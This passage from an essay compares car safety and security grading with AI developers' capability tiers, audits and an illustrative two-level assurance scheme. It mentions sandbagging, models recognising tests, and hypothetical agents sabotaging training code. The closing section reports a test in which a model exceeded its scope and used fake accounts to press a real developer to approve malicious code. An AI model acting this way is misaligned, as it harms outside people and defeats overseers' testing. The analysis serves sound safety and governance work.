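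He therefore proposes that every safety-related signalling system meet all 41, which would make a separate security certificate at SL 1 unnecessary. He would otherwise keep safety and security requirements, and their certification, as separate as possible. A German railway guideline he describes sets the higher levels by judging the attacker's resources and know-how, without using the SIL. If the attacker has medium resources and knows the specific system, the level is SL 3. Engineers may lower the level by one if the attacker would have to be on site, could be traced, or could do little harm to safety.

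The draft European standard prEN 50742, on protecting machinery against corruption of its safety functions, comes closest to deriving security from safety. It supports the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which connecting a machine to other systems must not lead to hazardous situations. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, describe its safety-related security levels, which depend on what could happen to people if someone corrupted a safety function:

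- **Level 0** needs no specific security measures, because the function is isolated or corruption could not affect safety.
- **Level 1** protects against accidents and low-effort interference.
- **Level 2** protects against deliberate manipulation by moderately capable attackers.
- **Level 3** protects against sophisticated attackers in highly connected systems.
- **Level 4** is a possible extension for very exposed systems with a critical effect on safety.

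Engineers using these levels start from the harm, as they would in a HARA, but they also consider connections and attackers. Two machines with equally dangerous safety functions could get different levels if one were isolated and the other online.

Beuster and colleagues also measured the overhead of protection, using their own choice of cryptography for levels 0 to 3. On a wireless link with a 5-millisecond cycle, one radio track could serve eight devices without a safety protocol and four with one. Adding a four-byte code to authenticate each message reduced this to two, because the messages no longer fitted into the space available. The delay on this link grew by only 0.36 milliseconds on average. Going from level 1 to level 3 did not reduce capacity further, so almost all of the overhead came from reaching level 1.

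In the HORIBA MIRA (2026) slides, Wooderson proposes making security assessors as independent as safety assessors, which borrows something different from safety than the earlier cases do. The table lists what engineers take from safety in each case.

| Link | What it takes from safety | What security engineers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels modelled on ISO 26262 | The number of levels and a familiar way of working | A level for each of six security properties |
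| SL 1 for all safety-related signalling | The fact that the system is safety-related | Every level above SL 1 |
| prEN 50742 | The harm that corruption of a safety function could do | Which attackers and connections to protect against |
| Wooderson's assessment rules | The degrees of independence | The CAL |
| Safety impact in ISO/SAE 21434 | The severity classes | Attack vector, feasibility and the other kinds of impact |

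In each of these links, engineers reuse a scale, a rule or one of the inputs, and then do a security analysis. A particular ASIL or SIL does not determine a particular security level in any of them.

### Full conversion, a minimum CAL and shared severity

Three proposals are often confused in this dispute, and the objections apply more strongly to some than to others. The most ambitious is full conversion, in which the ASIL alone determines the CAL. A more modest proposal sets a minimum CAL for safety-relevant parts and lets the security team raise it. In the least ambitious, the two teams share only severity ratings.

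One level cannot be fully converted into the other, as the two standards' tables show. This comparison assumes that an attack causes the same injury as the malfunction. ASIL D always means S3, a severe impact, and the grid in ISO/SAE 21434 gives severe impacts CAL 2, 3 or 4, depending on the attack vector. ASIL D therefore rules out CAL 1, but no other ASIL rules out any CAL. For example, an event rated S3, E1 and C1 is QM, but it would be CAL 4 if an attacker could cause it over a network. An event rated S2, E4 and C3 is ASIL C, but it would be CAL 1 if the attacker needed physical access.

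The absence of the attack vector from the ASIL would be enough to prevent full conversion. For example, the headlamp system kept ASIL B while its CAL fell from 4 to 2 after the carmaker removed the wireless links. The objection about exposure is nearly as strong, because it means that the ASIL also contains misleading information. The objection about controllability is weaker, as EVITA demonstrated, but it still rules out copying the old rating.

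Product labels do not follow a conversion table either. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of operating systems and related software for cars. Of the fourteen products at ASIL D, ten have no CAL, three have CAL 2 and one has CAL 4. An older NVIDIA system at ASIL B also has CAL 2. A buyer who inferred one label from the other would often be wrong. However, the ratings are weak evidence about what the products need, since a vendor may not have sought a CAL.

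A minimum CAL is easier to defend. If it is too low, the threat analysis can correct it, and financial or privacy harm can raise the level further. The grid already sets such a minimum, because any goal with a severe impact gets at least CAL 2 whatever the attack vector. Engineers should base the minimum on severity, not the ASIL, so that a rare driving situation doesn't lower it. They should take the severity from the original safety goal, so that decomposition doesn't lower it either.

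Setting the minimum for ASIL D at CAL 4 would go too far, because it would require the greatest rigour even for parts that an attacker can reach only by dismantling the car. Breier and Hou's work suggests that the grid underrates some of these attacks, but they recommend requesting specific evidence about the hardware rather than more rigour in every activity. The wireless tests show that even basic protection can take capacity from the safety function it protects. Where no attacker could cause the hazard, there is no cybersecurity goal to assign a CAL to.

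The main danger of setting a minimum level is that people will treat it as the final level. If a contract requires "at least CAL 2", a supplier with a tight budget will probably deliver CAL 2, so the carmaker still has to finish its own analysis before signing.

None of the objections applies to sharing severity ratings, an approach ISO/SAE 21434 already uses. The safety and security teams agree on how badly a crash would hurt people, but the security team does not adopt the HARA's assumptions about how often the situation arises, how drivers react or whether two circuits fail together.

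The security team can't copy the safety team's severity ratings without checking them. An attacker may be able to cause a worse crash than the fault the safety team considered, for instance by disabling the airbags as well as the brakes. An attack can also hit many cars at once. EVITA took its severity scale from a draft of ISO 26262 and added a class 4 for life-threatening or fatal injuries in more than one vehicle. The example scale in ISO/SAE 21434 stops at severe, which corresponds to S3, so an attack that could kill one driver gets the same safety impact rating as one that could kill drivers across a fleet.

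## What AI developers' capability tiers grade

Developers of the most capable AI models also grade their products to decide how much protection each one needs. A model that can only summarise emails doesn't need the safeguards of one that could help a student make a biological weapon. Many developers therefore publish frameworks with capability tiers, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks.

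Three sets of capability tiers come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from 15 April 2025. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and the car standards are also voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

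### What each developer measures

Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that could automate the work of large research teams. The fourth concerns sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model crosses the sabotage threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so the rating depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. The exposure rating in a HARA similarly accounts for how a vehicle is used.

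OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each. "High" means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no further mitigations. Engineers likewise ignore planned safety mechanisms in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

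Developers assign these levels by testing the model, asking experts and making a judgement, whereas engineers can look up an ASIL in a table. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or trigger stronger safeguards too early. It now argues from all the evidence it has about a model.

The evidence is often inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then unreleased. ISO 26262 similarly requires engineers to choose the more conservative class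 when in doubt.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

At OpenAI, a model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability needs them during development too. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 document did not yet specify the Critical safeguards. Until OpenAI specifies them, its framework calls for halting further development.

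OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to have four levels, but version 2 dropped Low and Medium because they did not lead to specific commitments. Version 2 also removed persuasion, leaving it to rules on how people may use OpenAI's products, and made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for further research.

Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains and a security standard called Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which also merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers both additions improvements. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

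Anthropic's tiers have changed the most. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which referred both to models and to the safeguards they needed. From October 2024 the term covered only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still defined ASL standards as sets of technical and operational measures, but the February 2026 rewrite stopped using them for future models. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has in place.

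The rewrite also weakened the link between a threshold and its consequences. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its policy now lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delays mainly when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when its competitors have strong safety measures.

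Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. A carmaker could not use this argument to justify building brakes to ASIL B when they require ASIL D, because its own customers would bear most of the extra risk, whereas Anthropic is concerned with the total risk from every developer's models. But outsiders can rely less on a threshold whose consequences depend on competitors than on one with a fixed requirement.

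### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them. It applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, whether or not they are new.

Suppose evaluators find that science graduates can plan such an attack much better with a model than without it. Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 protections, including:

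- classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones
- controls on which trusted users may work without these classifiers
- tests by staff and paid outsiders who look for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards
- security measures against theft of the model

Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

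The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and asks whether that team would have needed the specialist if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the threshold from moving as tools improve.

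At this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry than it has undertaken to meet itself: even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe by stealing it.

OpenAI similarly rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

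These thresholds most resemble severity in a HARA or impact in a TARA, because they describe how much harm could follow if nobody intervened. They also include something like attack feasibility. The attack-potential method gives an attack 8 points for expertise if it needs several experts, and the score falls to 0 if a model lets a layman do the same work. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns this kind of change, because the model makes existing weapons available to more people.

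### Levels defined by the attacker

Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for protecting weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer at that level should probably be able to stop.

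| RAND level | Attackers to resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level cyber organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, when the target is a top priority |

RAND intends SL4 to withstand attacks by roughly a hundred skilled people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that cross either the higher weapons threshold or the automated research threshold.

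RAND's levels are close to targeted attack feasibility (TAF) because both set how strong a protection must be, though RAND defines that strength by the attacker's resources, as IEC 62443 does. Neither establishes how confident anyone should be that the protection works. Two developers could both claim SL4 even if one had outside specialists try to break in for a year and the other only filled in a checklist.

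A developer can also change which attackers a tier covers without changing the model. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

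Under Anthropic's current recommendations, the required security would also depend on politics. Developers would have to resist the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If a powerful state joined such a regime, developers under the same regime would no longer need to secure their weights against it.

### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky, the board and the trust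 must also approve the report.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. They see almost everything and publish their disagreements. ISO 26262 requires less independence even at ASIL D, where the assessor can work for the carmaker.

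However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that a model has not, it would also skip the mandatory review. ISO 26262 closes this gap for the HARA. Anthropic has partial remedies, since the trust can demand an outside review at any time and at least 200 employees see the full report. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

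Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI brings in outsiders to test models or safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". The analysis of version 3.1 calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

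### Whether any tier grades the evidence

A CAL or an ASIL sets how thoroughly engineers should check their work. Anthropic comes closest to doing this for AI. For the sabotage threshold, it accepts a fairly simple argument at first, based on what the model can't do, but expects more evidence as the risk becomes harder to dismiss. For the automated research threshold, it calls for "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems might by then produce much of the evidence and could manipulate it.

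Anthropic also attaches a measurable testing standard to that threshold. Its own testers should be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026 for classifiers that guard against biological weapons. It compared the results of an automated system it had built with those of bug bounties held between April and September. This makes the testing more rigorous, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

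These requirements do not form a scale, because Anthropic does not list methods for each tier or define intermediate degrees of independence. Two developers could therefore read the policy correctly and still disagree about what a "strong argument" is. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about sabotage into numbered claims, many with a stated likelihood. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, and only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did. These phrases express confidence in the conclusions but don't grade the work behind them, so a careless team could use the same words. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which would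 not qualify as an independent assessor under any car standard.

| Level | Input | What it sets | Does it grade rigour or independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL | Severity, exposure and controllability | Development methods, hardware targets and assessment | Both |
| CAL | Impact and attack vector | Breadth and depth of engineering work | Rigour, and some independence in the draft revision |
| TAF | The risk the customer will accept | How hard an attack must be | Neither |
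| RAND security levels | The attacker to resist | Strength of protection for model weights | Neither |
| Anthropic's thresholds | What a model can do and, for sabotage, how people use it | Safeguards, and the argument that they suffice | Partly, without a scale |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | The severe harm a model could make possible | Safeguards before release or during development | Neither |
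| Google DeepMind's critical levels | Ability that could cause severe harm without further mitigations | Security and deployment mitigations | No separate scale; the company relies on internal judgement |

Most AI tiers therefore combine the size of a risk with the strength of the protection against it. Unlike an ASIL, they do not set how rigorously that protection must be checked.

### The dispute over perplexity

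In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over what a shared limit on AI ability should measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair worry until someone sets the numbers.

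The suggested yardstick, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words, but the calculation is the same. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

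The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it on a shared set of texts without agreeing on which dangerous tasks to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to counting computing power, since much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models:

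| Comparison | Loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on a model's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Krisper found the same fault in the ASIL table and calls it risk inversion.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

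Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of dividing words into tokens was a trick or an honest improvement. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and developers could improve the rules later.

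How much a cap would slow development is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

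The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had already named advances outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Why the input must be stable and hard to game

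Safeguards take months to build, so developers need to know well in advance which ones a model will require. Anthropic set its goal for automated jailbreak testing in February 2026 and reached it in October. By contrast, after only a few days of new results, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The CAL scheme avoids such surprises by using the attack vector, which rarely changes during development.

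Anthropic's automated research threshold shows how hard it is to find a comparable input for AI. A model can cross it by replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the likely cause is automation, and the trend points to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

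That rate also depends on hiring, spending on chips and other things unrelated to how dangerous a model is. If AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress disappeared, the overall rate might not change, and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic accepts this result because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. It revised the definition twice between February and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

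An input also has to be hard to manipulate for people who would benefit from a lower rating. A carmaker can reduce an ASIL by dividing driving situations too finely, and a developer under a perplexity cap would have similar reasons to choose an unusual training method. Unlike a car part, an AI model might itself affect the result. OpenAI is studying sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms on a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

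Perplexity is stable, because later training and better tools don't change the original pretrained model's score. A stable input is enough for a CAL, because the carmaker tracks the changing risk separately. A perplexity cap, however, would decide whether a developer may build a more powerful model. If nobody also measured what models could do after further training, developers could comply with the cap while the danger it was meant to limit kept growing.

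## How graded assurance could work for AI capability tiers

AI developers' current capability tiers mostly don't specify how thoroughly to check a model's safeguards, but researchers have begun to propose scales that would.

### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so an auditor could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

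| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | For a few weeks, the answers of one system with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | No sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | For months, some of the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing power, and staff from several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
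| AAL-3 | For years, all models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuously, tamper-evident records from the hardware up, with unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

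At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor relies on direct evidence, reruns some of the company's tests, and checks that customers get the same model the auditor examined. Both levels can expose mistakes and sloppiness, but probably not fraud. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company is cheating. Brundage and colleagues envision using it to verify, for example, an agreement between the United States and China.

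They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

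Brundage and colleagues make two recommendations about which audits need which level and deliberately leave the rest open. They say only that a higher level makes sense where a mistaken audit would do more damage or the company has more reason to cut corners. Car engineers would find the requirements familiar, but they would not find the table they use to determine which level applies.

### Whether AI needs a safety integrity level

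Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that AI needs a SIL, the industrial counterpart of an ASIL, whenever it performs a safety-relevant task. Engineers set a SIL by asking what would happen if a control system misbehaved. They treat the system as a black box, so it makes no difference whether it contains ordinary software or a neural network. A nursing robot that gives patients medicine would need a SIL, while an assistance system normally wouldn't if a person can always override it.

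How a component works internally matters when engineers have to show that it meets its level. Braband and Schäbe regard most machine learning as statistics. Training fits a curve to examples, and some new cases will fall on the wrong side of the curve. They would count these errors as random failures and give the AI a share of the failure budget. If a safety goal allows 10 dangerous failures per billion hours and the hardware accounts for 7, the network may cause up to 3.

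Checking this requires calculating how often the network errs. Braband and Schäbe do so for a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. If left objects average 0 and right objects average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off at 3 misplaces about one object in 740. The example assumes that engineers know the true distributions, which is why Braband and Schäbe call it academic, and nobody knows those distributions for the questions people ask a chatbot.

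The alternative is a long record of use without failures. Braband and Schäbe give a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and note that engineers can rarely collect that many. A chatbot that ten million people use for half an hour a day would reach 300 million hours in two months. But the developer would have to know that no failures occurred in that time, and each new version would restart the count.

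ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the final draft of the specification ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI inside a vehicle, such as a network that detects pedestrians. Unlike ISO 26262, it addresses insufficient performance as well as malfunction, because a detector can fail to detect someone in an unusual coat without any fault in its chips or code.

The specification supplements ISO 26262, and one clause explains how to apply that standard to AI systems. Under ISO 26262, a detector that carries a requirement from an ASIL B safety goal inherits ASIL B like any other component. The specification mostly adds guidance on how engineers justify the claim that the detector is safe enough. They derive requirements for the AI, manage the quality and completeness of its data, test it and build an assurance argument from the evidence. One clause discusses how far numerical targets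 can support such an argument and where it has to rely on qualitative reasoning.

Both approaches set the level by the consequences of failure in a particular use. That is easy for a pedestrian detector, which has only one use. A general-purpose model might help with homework in one place and run laboratory equipment in another, so any level has to be assigned to a particular use of the model.

### An illustrative scheme with two levels

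The scheme below is the author's own illustration, and nobody has adopted or tried it. It gives each way of offering a model two levels, each from 1 to 4: a behaviour level for harm the model does without anyone intending it, and a misuse level for harm people do with the model's help. Combining them into one level would raise the same objections as converting an ASIL into a CAL.

| Rating | Worst credible harm | Route of access | Human ability to notice and stop the harm |
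|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people die or are ruined | Internal use by vetted staff | Someone would normally catch it before it took effect |
| 2 | Many people die, or a region loses a vital service | Public service, where the developer can refuse requests | People would probably notice in time to limit it |
| 3 | Thousands die, or society suffers damage that nobody can undo | Released weights, which anyone can run and alter | It could be complete before anyone noticed |

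The levels follow from two sums, with a maximum of 4:

behaviour level = harm + human ability − 1

misuse level = harm + route of access − 1

If the worst credible harm is below rating 1, the model gets no level for that kind of harm, much like a QM result in a HARA. The sums are shorthand for a table of judgements, and Krisper's objection to adding ranks also applies to them.

Route of access corresponds to the attack vector in a CAL. A company chooses it deliberately and rarely changes it. Human ability resembles controllability in an ASIL, but it counts only towards the behaviour level, since people who misuse a model try not to be noticed. The scheme has no exposure rating because a model with millions of users encounters rare situations every day, and a misaligned model might misbehave only when one arises.

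Raters ignore safeguards such as classifiers and automatic monitors, for the same reason that a HARA excludes planned safety mechanisms. They count people who would see the model's work anyway, such as a customer who reads a letter before sending it. When in doubt, they choose the higher rating. Someone outside the company reviews the ratings, whatever the level.

| Level | Depth of testing | Evidence | Assessor |
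|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard tests for known dangers | Recorded results and a written argument | An employee who did not build the model |
| 2 | Also several weeks in which specialists try to draw out hidden abilities | Results that another team can reproduce | An employee outside the development team with a different superior |
| 3 | Also months of tests with safeguards removed, using the tools and permissions of the actual service | Full safety argument and raw logs | An outside organisation with AAL-2 access |
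| 4 | Also continuous testing, including of the test methods themselves | Evidence that would hold even if the model tried to mislead its testers | Several outside organisations with AAL-3 access, paid by someone other than the developer |

Level 4 requires a kind of access that may not be practical yet. A developer that reached Level 4 today would have to either restrict the model's use enough to lower its level or publish the shortfall.

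The developer states how strong the safeguards must be separately from the levels, as a customer does with a targeted attack feasibility (TAF). For misuse, it could specify how much time, skill and money an attacker should need, and for unintended behaviour, the most harmful action the model should be able to complete before something stops it.

### One model offered in two ways

Suppose a company has a model that can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. The company offers the model to the public as a chatbot that cannot operate other software. Its researchers also use the model as an agent that works through long tasks alone and edits the code for training the company's next model.

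| | Public chatbot | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from unintended behaviour | 1: wrong medical advice kills a user | 3: the agent sabotages the training of a far more capable model |
| Human ability to notice and stop it | 2: users or their doctors would catch many errors | 3: researchers cannot read every change |
| **Behaviour level** | **2** | **4** |
| Harm from misuse | 3: a biological weapon | 3: a biological weapon |
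| Route of access | 2: public service | 1: vetted staff |
| **Misuse level** | **4** | **3** |

If the chatbot and the agent each had a single level, set at the higher of their two, both would be at level 4, and the company would not know where to concentrate its testing. With two levels, outside specialists keep looking for jailbreaks in the chatbot, while a few weeks of expert testing are enough for its ordinary mistakes. For the agent, the company works hardest on finding out whether it would sabotage code and whether anyone would notice.

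The company might require that a skilled outsider be unable to get complete instructions for a weapon from the chatbot after a month of trying. For the agent, it might require that no change to the training code takes effect without approval from a person and a separate monitor. The assurance levels then set how hard assessors must try to show that the systems fail these requirements.

If the company released the weights, the misuse sum would be 5 and the level would be 4, the same as for the chatbot, but the safeguards would have to be different. Classifiers would no longer help, so the company would need to show that the model itself lacked the dangerous knowledge and could not easily regain it through further training.

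Theft is a weak point of the scheme. Internal use has a route-of-access rating of 1, but theft of the weights would make it close to a public release. The company can address this by requiring strong security for the weights. Raters who think theft is likely could also justify a route rating of 3.

### When abilities change faster than the assessment

Engineers settle a car's architecture years before sale, but a developer can change what a chatbot does in an afternoon. If the company lets the chatbot browse the web and buy things, the worst harm from unintended behaviour might rise from 1 to 2 and the behaviour level from 2 to 3, even though the weights are the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift, and they want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds. Levels in the illustrative scheme would also need to expire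 when the model version, its tools or its users change.

A new model is a bigger problem because level 3 testing takes months, and the model could be out of date before it ends. Anthropic lists sudden changes in abilities and tendencies with scale among the limitations of its August risk assessment. A developer could set the level from a forecast before training and choose the higher level if the forecast was uncertain. It would sometimes do more testing than the model needed.

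Assessors who already know the company could also start sooner. METR (2026), in a June progress report, considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments would also reduce what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor approves the public product but never sees a riskier model that staff use internally.

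Even the abilities of an existing model can be hard to establish. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic's finding about its abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

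In the next round, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A scheme that assigns the higher tier when in doubt would have treated them as having crossed it.

### A model that acts like an attacker

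The behaviour level borrows the idea of a malfunction from ISO 26262. Unlike a malfunctioning vehicle system, an AI model may choose when to misbehave and conceal that it is doing so.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how often a released model would do this. Still, the behaviour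 resembles a planned attack more than a component failure.

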